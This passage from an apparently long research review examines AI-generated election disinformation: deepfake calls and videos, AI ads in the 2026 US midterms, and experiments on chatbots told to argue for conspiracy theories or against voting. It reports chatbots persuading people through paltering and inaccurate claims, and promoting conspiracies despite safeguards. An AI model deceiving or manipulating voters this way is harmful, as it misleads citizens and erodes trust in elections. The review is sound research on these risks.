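The harder problem is that Kramer did not choose people at random. Voters with a phone number on file may be older or more settled than others, and so more likely to vote. Adjusting for age and past voting would help. The best comparison would be with people on the same list whom the company did not call, if there were any. Kramer had asked for about 25,000 calls and expected them to finish by 8:45 p.m., but the last one went out at 7:12. If names were left over, and the company had dialled in an order unrelated to voting habits,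 this comparison would be close to a randomised experiment.

Even that comparison would measure the effect of a fake that journalists exposed the next morning. A call that nobody reported before the polls closed might do more damage.

Voting records also don't measure trust. Researchers could survey both groups, but if 2% of people answered, each group would have about 190 respondents, and the survey could reliably detect only a change in confidence of almost 0.3 standard deviations or more. That is twice the fall that four tweets alleging fraud caused in the 2018 experiment, and there is little reason to expect that the call had a larger effect than the tweets, since it did not criticise the vote count.

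### Slovakia in 2023 and Ireland in 2025

A recording that circulated in Slovakia shortly before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023 was closer to a fraud claim. Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the election, partly by buying votes. Šimečka and the journalist both said the conversation was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. The audio was harder to rebut because it spread during the legal quiet period before the vote, when media coverage of the campaign is restricted.

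Progressive Slovakia finished second, about five points behind Robert Fico's party, Smer. Smer had led many of the polls that year, and nobody knows how many voters heard the recording before they voted or how many of them believed it, so the result cannot show that the recording decided the election, though some foreign commentators suggested it had. The recording's effect on voter confidence is also unknown. A listener could have concluded that Slovak elections were for sale without changing their vote, and only a survey of people who had and had not heard the recording could have detected that.

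The Irish fake of October 2025 imitated a news bulletin from the national broadcaster, RTÉ. It appeared to show Catherine Connolly, the leading candidate for president, withdrawing from the race a few days before the vote. Another candidate had withdrawn earlier that month, which made the story more believable. Anyone who believed it would have had little reason to vote for her, but the video did not cast doubt on the honesty of the count.

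Connolly won with about 63% of the vote, almost half a million votes ahead of her nearest rival. With a margin that large, the fake could have kept thousands of her supporters at home without affecting the outcome. Turnout was slightly higher than at the previous presidential election in 2018, but the two contests were too different for the comparison to show whether the fake reduced turnout.

### AI content in the 2026 midterms

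In the 2026 US midterms, campaigns themselves used AI openly and on a large scale. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, looked for AI-made ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and having staff examine the ads it already collected. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) gives the counts for May and September, and Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026) gives the October count.

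| Count published in 2026 | AI ads identified | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million |
| September | 164 | just under $80 million |
| October | 220 | over $137 million |

By 12 November, political campaigns had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. The comparable spending figure for the whole 2024 cycle was $50,000.

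These figures are minimums, because no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose AI and 69% of the ads in the September count carried no disclaimer. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026), two of the project's directors, blame inconsistent state laws. But the dollar amounts can also exaggerate the role of AI, because they cover the full cost of showing each ad, including ads that campaigns only enhanced with AI. They also don't show whether an ad was false.

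Most of the ads that attracted attention were about candidates. One showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton. An ad from the Texas Senate candidate Ken Paxton used an AI version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, to deliver remarks Talarico really had made, though Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* notes that the ad changed some wording and left out context. Such ads may mislead people about whom to vote for, but they make no false claims about voting procedures.

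Documented cases of AI-generated falsehoods about voting procedures are much harder to find. In October New York's attorney general warned that fabricated images, audio and video had become harder to recognise and that chatbots could give wrong polling places and deadlines, but did not report an actual incident (*New York warns voters to verify AI-generated election claims before sharing* (2026)).

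Tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, showed how easily people could make such material. Ahmed (2026), who worked on the tests, writes in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories in conversation. Yet ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all produced images supporting them, such as pictures of election workers stuffing ballot boxes. The tests do not show how many such images voters saw.

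The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that there were few. A television ad leaves a public record, but a phone call or private message may not. The New Hampshire call came to light quickly partly because Kramer used the number of a real person who answered the phone.

#### Why rising confidence does not settle the question

Confidence in elections rose after the midterms, most of all among Democrats, who had won. But the winner effect and relief at a calm election day could easily have hidden a small loss of confidence caused by AI fakes that only some voters saw.

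The "before" interviews in the States United panel took place in the last week of October, after campaigns had spent at least $137 million of the $187 million. If AI content had lowered people's confidence over the summer, the baseline would already have included the loss.

Election results are no better as a test. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Talarico won his race despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. His win is good evidence that deepfakes do not guarantee defeat, but like Biden's win in New Hampshire, it doesn't show how many votes the fakes cost him, or gained him if they annoyed people. Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that researchers who met shortly before the midterms still considered AI's effectiveness in elections an open question.

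### Do reach and demand limit the harm?

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that fears about AI and elections focus too much on how easy it is to produce falsehoods. A false claim has no effect unless people see it, and voters' attention is limited. The people who consume most misinformation tend to seek it out because it fits what they already think. They already have more than enough of it, and extra supply would matter only if some of their demand were unmet.

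More realistic fakes may not help much either. Someone who wants to allege fraud can put a false caption on an old photograph, and people who like the story will rarely demand better evidence. Simon and Altay also think people judge a video more by who shares it than by how real it looks.

They add that even well-funded campaigns struggle to change minds. They cite a large experiment in which researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout or on whether people saw the election as legitimate. The finding on legitimacy is unusually relevant to voter confidence, but the experiment removed all political ads, so it cannot isolate the effect of the few that may have alleged fraud.

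Kapoor and Narayanan reached a similar conclusion in 2024 after reviewing 78 political deepfakes collected by the magazine WIRED. About half were not meant to deceive, and people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. A WIRED contributor objected, in a comment on their article, that such a collection includes only content that somebody has recognised as AI-generated, so it would miss the best fakes. A review of fakes also cannot measure their effect on the people who saw them.

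Both reviews also predate the 2026 campaign. Linzer and Harper (2025) warned in *Countdown to the Midterms* that the absence of a catastrophe in 2024 "should not be mistaken for stability", and the rise in spending from $50,000 to $187 million supports their warning. The increase weakens any argument that AI content is too rare to matter. It also partly answers the point about reach, since a campaign that buys television time can reach viewers who aren't looking for its ads.

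The increase does not refute the rest of the sceptics' case, because they expected AI content to become more common and argued that it would persuade few people anyway. The 2026 ads were also mostly attacks on candidates, so their number is weak evidence about fraud claims or false voting instructions.

The argument from demand is strong for fraud claims. Politicians have supplied such claims for years without AI, and in the 2018 experiment, eight tweets did little more damage than four. The argument is weaker for false voting instructions. The New Hampshire call, which advised people to skip the primary, went to a list of likely Democratic voters who had not asked for it. It did not need to fit their political views because it seemed to come from Biden, a president of their own party.

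Simon and Altay doubt that AI can do much to make a source seem more trustworthy, but cloning the president's voice was an attempt to do so. AI was not essential for impersonating a trusted source, since the Canadian callers of 2011 had pretended to be the election agency without it. With AI, Kramer got a passable imitation of the president in 76 minutes for $150. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more influence where little other information circulates, and a last-minute message about a local polling place may be such a case.

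## Fabricated video, audio and text compared with human-made falsehoods

AI let Kramer imitate the president for $150, but a human impersonator might have persuaded just as many people. To find out whether AI makes a false message more persuasive, researchers must keep the message the same and change only how they produce or present it. Several teams have done this with videos, recordings and texts that people cannot reply to. Nearly all of their fakes were about a politician's words or character, so the results are only indirect evidence about voter confidence.

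### Why AI might or might not help

People tend to trust video more than text because it looks more like real life, a tendency that psychologists call the realism heuristic. AI can imitate someone the audience already trusts, write fluent text in many languages and adapt a message to its reader. Experts surveyed for *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026) rated video deepfakes the most threatening format, with an average score of 6.19, compared with 5.91 for audio, 5.74 for images and 5.57 for text.

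However, a damaging fake has to show a politician doing something bad, and the worse the act, the less it fits what viewers know of that person. Partisans also doubt bad news about their own side in any format. Rossi and Mottelson (2026) found that distorted pictures and other traces of deepfake software make a video less credible. Finally, a false headline already convinces many readers, so a video can add less.

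### Video, audio and text

In autumn 2020, Barari, Lucas and Munger tested these ideas on 5,724 Americans for *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. Participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Most feeds also included either a campaign attack ad or an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an impersonator's sketch, an audio recording or text. The rest contained only the real stories.

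The video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 950 people, and the margin of error on the difference between video and text is about 4.5 points. The experiment therefore rules out that the video was much more deceptive than the text, but not that it was slightly more deceptive. The video also made people feel more negative about Warren, but not significantly more than the audio, the text or the attack ad did.

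In a second task, the same people tried to pick out deepfakes from a feed of eight news clips. Only 21% recognised a fake in which Hillary Clinton made an uncontroversial remark about her opponent's tax plan, whereas 89% recognised one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation. The dull fake was far more convincing, which matters for false voting instructions because a video of an official calmly giving the wrong polling date would also be dull.

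Later research has not settled whether video has an advantage. In *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 studies published up to April 2024 and found only six that compared deepfakes with other formats. In four of them, deepfakes were no more credible than text, or no better at creating false memories. In the other two, people rated deepfakes as more vivid and credible.

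In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed 2,085 participants fake evidence of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal involving an innocent politician. The fake videos substantially damaged participants' attitudes towards the politician, their emotions and their willingness to vote for the politician, but the text-only fakes did not.

One likely reason for the contrast with the Warren experiment is that Dan's politician was fictitious, as Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler note in *Beyond Credibility* (2025). Most Americans who follow politics already had an opinion of Warren, and her supporters had a reason to doubt the scandal. Dan's participants had no such reason because they had never heard of the politician. A fabricated video of election fraud would often show an unknown poll worker, so in this respect Dan's experiment may be a better guide to how people would react.

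Whether video is more credible than other formats also depends on the subject of the claim. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, showed 982 Americans false claims as text, AI-generated images or video. Video was more credible when the claim was about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but the formats were equally credible when it was about the disappearance of flight MH370.

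#### A student's fakes in Ireland

*Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study in which Gillian Murphy and colleagues asked an undergraduate to make the most convincing political deepfakes he could with publicly available tools. They then tested the deepfakes on 443 people in Ireland. Each participant saw two true news stories and one invented story about either Simon Harris, now the deputy prime minister, or Mary Lou McDonald, the opposition leader.

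Of the participants who read the invented story as text, 6% said they remembered the event, compared with 14% of those given homemade audio or video and 25% of those given a better deepfake from a paid service. The groups were small, because the researchers divided 443 people among several versions of two stories, but the gap between 6% and 25% is large.

Voting intentions followed a different pattern. The paid-for video reduced people's stated willingness to vote for Harris by 23%, and the audio reduced it by 31%. The audio's larger effect suggests that realistic pictures were not what changed people's minds. None of the versions changed willingness to vote for McDonald, so the story seems to have mattered at least as much as the format.

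Asking people about fakes also changed how they judged the stories. When the researchers asked participants which stories were false, a question people aren't asked while scrolling through a feed, more than three-quarters identified the invented one, but a third also picked a true one.

### AI and ordinary editing

Comparing video with text cannot show what AI adds, because people have faked videos for decades without it. A "cheapfake" is a video altered with ordinary editing, such as cutting or slowing. Dan tested cheapfakes and deepfakes and found that they did similar damage.

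In spring 2023, Weikmann and colleagues compared three ways of presenting 802 Austrians with the same false claim, that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. They started with a real interview in which she spoke about Christian values. One group saw the real clip with a caption that made the false claim. For a second group, the researchers also edited in remarks from her other interviews. A third group saw a deepfake in which she said that Christian refugees were "particularly welcome". The comparison group saw the real clip with an accurate caption.

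The table gives average answers on scales of 1 to 7.

| Version | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | Opinion of her integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Real clip, accurate caption | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Real clip, false caption | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Ordinary editing | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 4.01 | 3.54 |

The edited video raised belief in the false claim by 0.44 SD and the deepfake raised it by 0.30 SD. Only the deepfake significantly lowered people's opinion of von der Leyen, also by 0.30 SD. However, the effects of the two fakes did not differ significantly on either measure. With about 200 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 SD or more, and their effects were only about 0.12 SD apart on both measures.

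Participants found the deepfake the least credible of the four videos. It scored 0.32 SD below the edited video and 0.63 SD below the accurately captioned one. *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (Hameleers, 2024) also found that video fakes were no more credible than the same disinformation in another form.

None of the fakes changed agreement with three broader false statements, such as the claim that most European Union politicians oppose admitting Muslim refugees. People changed their minds about the person in the video but not about the institutions around her. Similarly, the Arizona fact-check changed beliefs about printers but not about the national count.

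People who want to mislead voters often do so without AI. LSE's *Seeing is believing* (2025) describes a collection of misleading images and videos from social media feeds in several countries. Cropped, edited or mislabelled items outnumbered AI-generated ones in Belgium, France and the United Kingdom. AI-generated items were the majority only in the United States.

### Harm without belief

A deepfake can hurt a politician even when viewers don't believe it. Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that Michael Hameleers and colleagues showed this in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some participants watched a genuine political speech and others watched a deepfake. In the American deepfake, the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed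 the Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, seemed to give an extreme speech against immigration.

Participants in both countries found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, yet thought less of the politicians after watching the deepfakes. The drop was largest among the politicians' own supporters, probably because opponents already had a low opinion of them. Americans who saw the Pelosi video twice thought even less of her, although they did not find it any more believable. Watching the video did not make people more sympathetic to the riot.

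Implausible fakes may do more damage than plausible ones. Von Sikorski and Hameleers (2025), in *Disinformation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe an experiment in which the deepfakes furthest from political reality were the least credible but lowered opinions of the politician most. A viewer who doubts that Pelosi said something outrageous may still be left with an unpleasant association. It is less clear that fake videos of ballot fraud would have a similar effect. If viewers decide that a video of a poll worker destroying ballots is fake, it gives them no reason to think this happened, though it may leave them vaguely suspicious.

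#### Fading and fact-checks

Most of the damage to Pelosi's and Buma's reputations had faded by the end of the week. In 2024, Boudreau and colleagues tested the real video of Trump alleging fraud and could not detect its effect after a week.

Ching and colleagues had suggested the opposite might happen through a "sleeper effect", in which people remember a claim but forget why they doubted it, so its influence grows. None of the studies they reviewed could have detected one, because the researchers always questioned participants immediately. The experiment with Pelosi and Buma shows no sign of a sleeper effect within a week, but a longer delay might give a different result.

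Fact-checks made people even less likely to believe the Pelosi and Buma videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. In Dan's experiment, by contrast, a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the harm and in some cases removed it.

The difference may come from how each fake harmed the politician. Dan's videos accused an unknown politician of specific wrongdoing. If viewers thought less of the politician because they believed the accusation, learning that it was false would remove the reason. Viewers of the Pelosi and Buma videos mostly doubted them from the start, so a fact-check had little belief to correct. Weikmann and colleagues tested whether finding a video credible explained why people accepted its false claim and found no significant link, which also suggests that harm need not depend on credibility.

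A fabricated video of ballot fraud is more like Dan's videos, since it makes a specific accusation against people the viewer doesn't know. This similarity is a reason to expect fact-checks to reduce belief in the video, though not necessarily to restore confidence in the count.

How much the fading helps also depends on when the fake appears. If it appears a month before an election, most of its effect may be gone by polling day even without a correction, but the effect of one that appears two days before may be near its strongest when people vote.

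### How old the tools were

Deepfake software has improved much faster than researchers can publish experiments. The table shows how the researchers made the fakes, and when people saw them or the results came out.

| Study | Date | How the researchers made the fakes | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barari and colleagues | autumn 2020 | industry partners and a professional actor | audio, text, a sketch, an attack ad |
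| Pelosi and Buma videos (Petrova) | 2021 | altered video with voice actors | genuine speeches |
| Weikmann and colleagues | spring 2023 | the Reface app and a voice imitator | false caption, ordinary editing |
| Dan | published 2025 | AI and ordinary video editing | text |
| Irish fakes (Hedrih) | published 2025 | a student with public tools, plus a paid service | audio, text |
| Amacher and colleagues | published 2026 | open-source and low-cost software | the same script from a real speaker |

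Human performers helped make the fakes in the experiments of 2020, 2021 and 2023, so those results provide little evidence about cloned voices like the one in New Hampshire. The Pelosi and Buma videos had small visual glitches and slightly unnatural sound. Weikmann and colleagues note that in other studies, people found high-quality deepfakes as credible as authentic videos. Older experiments may therefore underestimate how many people a current fake would deceive.

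The most recent experiment supports this. In *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (Utah Valley University, June 2026), Amacher, Banner and colleagues asked 632 Americans how they would vote on a fictional housing measure. Each person then watched one real or AI-generated video for or against the measure and answered again. TechBuzz News (2026) reports that the team made the deepfakes in one weekend on an old laptop. They filmed two researchers reading the same script, then used AI to replace one person's face and voice with the other's.

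Only 16.4% of the people who saw a deepfake recognised it, even after the researchers told them that their video might be one, and 58.7% thought it was real. Overall, participants guessed "deepfake" 19.3% of the time. If half of them saw real videos, about 22% of that half must have called a real video fake, so people were no more likely to suspect a deepfake than a real video.

The evidence on persuasion is much weaker. Amacher and colleagues found no significant difference between real and AI-generated videos in how much opinions changed, and concluded that deepfakes influence voters as effectively as real media. But they measured only the size of each person's change, not its direction, so someone who turned against the measure after watching a video in favour of it counted the same as someone the video won over. People also tend to change their answers a little when asked the same question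 twice. The study had no group that watched no video, so the similar changes could mean that both kinds of video persuaded people or that neither did.

The experiment was also too small to detect differences smaller than about 0.22 SD between real and AI-generated videos. The speakers argued for or against a policy, so the experiment tested the effect of a fake speaker rather than a false claim. The results show that a small team can now replace a person's face and voice without making viewers suspicious. Impersonation is therefore a more realistic threat than the experiments from 2020 and 2021 suggest, even if an impersonated message is no more persuasive than a genuine one.

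### AI-written and human-written text

Readers are nearly as bad at recognising AI-written text. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people did little better than chance at telling it from human writing, and worse as the models grew larger. In one, by Kreps and colleagues, readers found political messages written by a GPT model as credible as those written by journalists.

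The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes from many experiments that AI-generated content changes people's beliefs at least as effectively as content from human non-experts. For static text, AI can match human experts. These findings are about persuasive writing in general, much of it true or a matter of opinion. Far fewer studies directly compare AI-written and human-written falsehoods, and fewer still compare false claims about elections.

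The best guess is that a fraud claim written by AI has the same effect as a similar claim written by a person. A language model could easily have written Lyons and Workman's invented article about rigged voting machines, and there is little reason to think readers would have reacted differently if one had. The effect of the 2018 fraud tweets is harder to match, because an unknown account lacks the standing of a president or a senator, however well written its posts are.

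The experiments that compare video, audio and text can't show whether tailoring a message to each person would make it more persuasive, because everyone in a group received the same version of a story.

### The missing experiment on ballot fraud

No published experiment appears to have shown people AI-made footage of ballot fraud and then measured their confidence in elections. The closest experiments used either Lyons and Workman's invented article or the real video of Trump alleging fraud. Both presented a politician's accusation. A fabricated video could appear to show the fraud itself, which might be more convincing.

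Some research links AI disinformation to distrust of elections without such an experiment. *Exploring the effects of AI-generated disinformation* (2025), a conference paper, connects exposure to AI disinformation with political cynicism, and cynicism with a greater likelihood of rejecting election results. But the link between cynicism and rejecting results is a correlation, and existing distrust of elections may make people more cynical about politics.

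The experiments on politicians suggest conflicting answers about what a fraud video might do. Most viewers would not know the poll workers in the video, so they could not say that stuffing ballots was out of character for them, which was one of the main defences that protected Warren. Supporters of the losing side might also want to believe the video, while supporters of the winning side would have the same reason to doubt it that Warren's supporters had. But someone could also make a fake without AI, by staging the scene with a few friends and a cardboard box or putting a false caption on old security footage, and Dan's results suggest that an AI version might do no more damage.

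To isolate the contribution of AI, researchers would need to compare an AI-made video with a staged or miscaptioned one, a written version of the same accusation and unrelated material, and ask everyone about confidence in the local and national counts. The sample would have to be large. Suppose the written accusation lowers confidence by 0.15 SD, as the 2018 tweets did, and the AI video lowers it by 0.20 SD. To detect the difference of 0.05 SD, each group would need

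2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 6,300 people.

Measuring confidence beforehand as well would reduce this to about 3,200 per group, if the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7. That is still more than three times the likely group size in the Warren experiment, and four groups would require nearly 13,000 participants. Researchers would also have to tell all of them afterwards that the fraud never happened, and the fact-check experiments don't show that this would fully restore their confidence.

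## Chatbots instructed to argue for a falsehood or against voting

Unlike a video or an article, a chatbot can ask a voter why she doubts a fraud story, answer her objection and keep offering new claims for as long as she keeps typing. Several teams have tested whether this exchange makes AI more persuasive, and whether it works as well for false conclusions as for true ones. They measured policy opinions, belief in a claim, candidate preference and stated likelihood of voting, but none measured voter confidence.

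### Why a conversation can persuade more than a post

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of reading an AI-written message and talking with a chatbot. Adults in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Some then read a 200-word message by GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, while others discussed the issue with the same model. The message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and the conversation moved them by 3.6 points more. With another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, the conversation moved opinions by 2.9 points more than the message did. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

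An American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found by contrast that interactive and personally tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments deserve more weight because they had 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, and a smaller study could easily miss a difference of three points. But the advantage may also depend on how the model uses the conversation.

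Tailoring arguments to the participant seems to explain little of the effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models information about a participant's views or background, the effect grew by only 0.43 points on average. A chatbot without that information can still respond to what the person types, so this result does not show how much answering objections contributes.

The number of factual claims mattered more. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten when given other instructions.

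*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar finding from before Canada's 2025 election. A chatbot arguing for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised the share of participants who said they would vote for his party by 7.2 percentage points. When the researchers told it to avoid facts, the gain was only 2.5 points. The same restriction did not clearly change the effect of a chatbot arguing for his Liberal opponent, Mark Carney.

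### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Facts help a chatbot argue for a candidate, but someone spreading a fraud claim has few good facts to use. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026) tested how well a chatbot could persuade people of claims like this. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated the chance that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75. GPT-4o then argued for the theory with a random half of them and against it with the others. Each participant could send up to ten messages.

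When the researchers did not require GPT-4o to be truthful, it raised belief in a theory by an average of 13.7 points when arguing for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against it. Arguing for the true position was not clearly more effective than arguing for the false one.

OpenAI's standard safeguards did not change this pattern. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with few safeguards and the second used the ordinary public version. Both versions promoted conspiracy theories about as well as they argued against them. When the chatbot argued for a theory, participants rated it as more informative and collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more, than when it argued against one.

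Some of the theories concerned elections, but only 56 participants chose one. Their belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory. It fell by 5.6 points when the chatbot argued against it, but this drop is not statistically significant. If these participants split evenly between the two groups, the margin of error on each average is probably eight or nine points. The results therefore suggest that a chatbot can strengthen belief in election conspiracies, but not that such beliefs are harder to weaken than others.

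After the chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory, participants believed that theory more strongly, but their belief in conspiracies in general rose only slightly. That general belief was measured with 15 questions, such as whether powerful groups secretly control events. The fact-check of the Arizona printer story had a similarly narrow effect.

#### An instruction to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. It still lowered belief by 11.2 points when arguing against a theory, but raised belief by only 4.8 points when arguing for one.

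Part of the drop came from the model failing to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where the researchers had told it to. In many of these, it began by arguing for the theory, then brought in accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. But even when the model did as instructed, its effect was less than half as large as in the earlier experiments.

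The remaining effect came largely from GPT-4o's paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. An automated fact-checker gave its claims an average accuracy score of 90 out of 100 when the model argued for a theory and 91 when it argued against one. A chatbot could palter about elections by pointing out that ballot printers in Maricopa County failed in 2022 and that the Republican candidate for governor lost narrowly. Voters could infer a plot from these facts even though a fact-checker would find no false statement to correct.

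An instruction to be truthful also depends on the chatbot's operator wanting it to be accurate, and it does not guarantee accuracy. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the election experiments, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note that models spread inaccuracies unevenly even when researchers explicitly tell them to be truthful.

#### A corrective conversation

Everyone who had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory then read a notice that the AI might have misled them. A second chatbot, which had the full transcript, rebutted the false claims. Afterwards, participants typically believed the theory less than they had at the start.

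This result is more encouraging than that of the 2018 fact-checks, but conditions were nearly ideal. The correction came within minutes, nobody could skip it, and it covered exactly what the person had heard. A voter misled in a private chat would probably not get such a correction, since fact-checkers would not know what the chatbot had told her.

Costello and colleagues corrected every participant straight away, as ethics required, so their experiments cannot show how long the false beliefs would have lasted. The British results suggest that a conversation's effects can last a month, but those conversations were about policy opinions, which people may hold on to longer than a surprising claim about a secret plot.

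### Persuasive models made more false claims

Chatbots can spread falsehoods without being instructed to. Hackenburg and colleagues used AI, validated against professional fact-checkers, to check 466,769 claims from their chatbot conversations and rated 81% of them accurate. Accuracy fell when they made the models more persuasive. For one version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under other instructions, compared with 62% when the researchers told it to focus on facts and evidence. For GPT-4.5, the figure fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

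The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Such a chatbot would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average one they tested. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% for the average chatbot. A participant would therefore hear roughly seven inaccurate claims instead of one. If the claims were about election fraud, correcting all seven would take far more work than correcting one tweet.

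However, the inaccurate claims do not seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all their experiments, inaccurate claims had no extra effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Models that produce many claims quickly may run out of good ones.

That seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where an instruction to be accurate removed most of the chatbot's power to promote a theory. The difference in topics probably explains this. Debates about taxes or immigration have plenty of true facts on both sides, so a model gains little by making things up. A conspiracy theory claims that something happened, and if it did not, the best evidence for it has to be false or misleading. A fraud claim is much more like a conspiracy theory than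 a policy opinion. The British test of made-up information was also weak, since it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### Arguing against voting

Before the 2024 presidential election, Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans to discuss the candidates with a chatbot. They randomly assigned the chatbot to favour either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They also told it to encourage its candidate's supporters to vote and to discourage the opponent's supporters from voting.

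Its suggested reasons for staying home were that voting takes time and one vote will not change the result, that abstaining can be a protest, and that people who feel torn or badly informed may act more responsibly by not voting. None of these is a false voting instruction or a fraud claim. The experiment therefore tests whether a chatbot can talk people out of voting, but not whether misinformation would help it do so.

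The chatbots did change how people felt about the candidates. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that after about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale of candidate preference. Participants separately rated how likely they were to vote, from 0 to 100, and the table shows how those ratings changed.

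| Participants | Chatbot favoured | Chatbot's aim | Change in stated likelihood of voting | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | Trump | encourage voting | +2.6 | 1.7 to 3.6 |
| Harris supporters | Harris | encourage voting | +2.4 | 1.7 to 3.1 |
| Harris supporters | Trump | discourage voting | +0.4 | −0.4 to 1.2 |
| Trump supporters | Harris | discourage voting | +0.2 | −0.7 to 1.2 |

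On average, people who heard arguments against voting did not become less likely to say they would vote. The intervals include a fall of at most 0.7 points. The 2016 Facebook ads that discouraged voting were associated with a larger drop of 1.9 points, but this was a drop in turnout, not in how likely people said they were to vote.

The random assignment shows that the encouraging chatbot left supporters of each candidate about two points more willing to vote than the discouraging one did. But the experiment had no group that discussed the election with a neutral chatbot, so it does not rule out that the arguments for abstaining had an effect. If simply talking about the candidates makes people a point more likely to say they will vote, those arguments may have cancelled most of that gain.

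People who were not already certain to vote responded more to the chatbots. At least half of the participants had already put their chance of voting at 100%, and among them the two chatbots' effects differed by less than one point. Among the rest, the difference was 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 points for Harris supporters. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and the whole difference may come from encouragement to vote. Still, a campaign that wanted to discourage voters would presumably target people who were unsure about voting.

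The discouragement may also have been weak. The chatbot had only three rounds to argue both for a candidate and against voting. In one published example, it mentioned that the person's vote might not matter much, then spent the rest of the message on Trump's record of appointing judges. A chatbot told only to discourage voting might be more effective. Lin and colleagues did not repeat the test in Canada or Poland, where they told the chatbots either to encourage voting or to avoid the subject.

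About a third of the effect on voters' preferences lasted more than a month, according to the published peer-review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). Nobody checked whether participants voted. Their stated likelihood of voting is a poor substitute for turnout here, because so many had already given the highest possible answer.

A chatbot could mislead a voter about the polling date without this kind of persuasion, because a voter who asks when the polls open is already willing to believe the answer. Chatbots sometimes give wrong answers to such questions even when no one has instructed them to.

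### The cost of getting voters to talk

A chatbot can persuade only people who talk to it, so *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates both the effect of a conversation and the cost of getting someone to have one.

The research began with two survey experiments involving 10,417 people. In the first, a chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower tuition fees at state colleges. It raised support for such benefits by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, about the same as a three-minute video of a teacher making the case (0.35 points). Five weeks later, more than half of each effect remained. In the second experiment, real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds were as persuasive as a newer Claude model or slightly more so.

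The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI. If the same is true of fraud claims, labeling the chatbot as an AI would not protect voters much.

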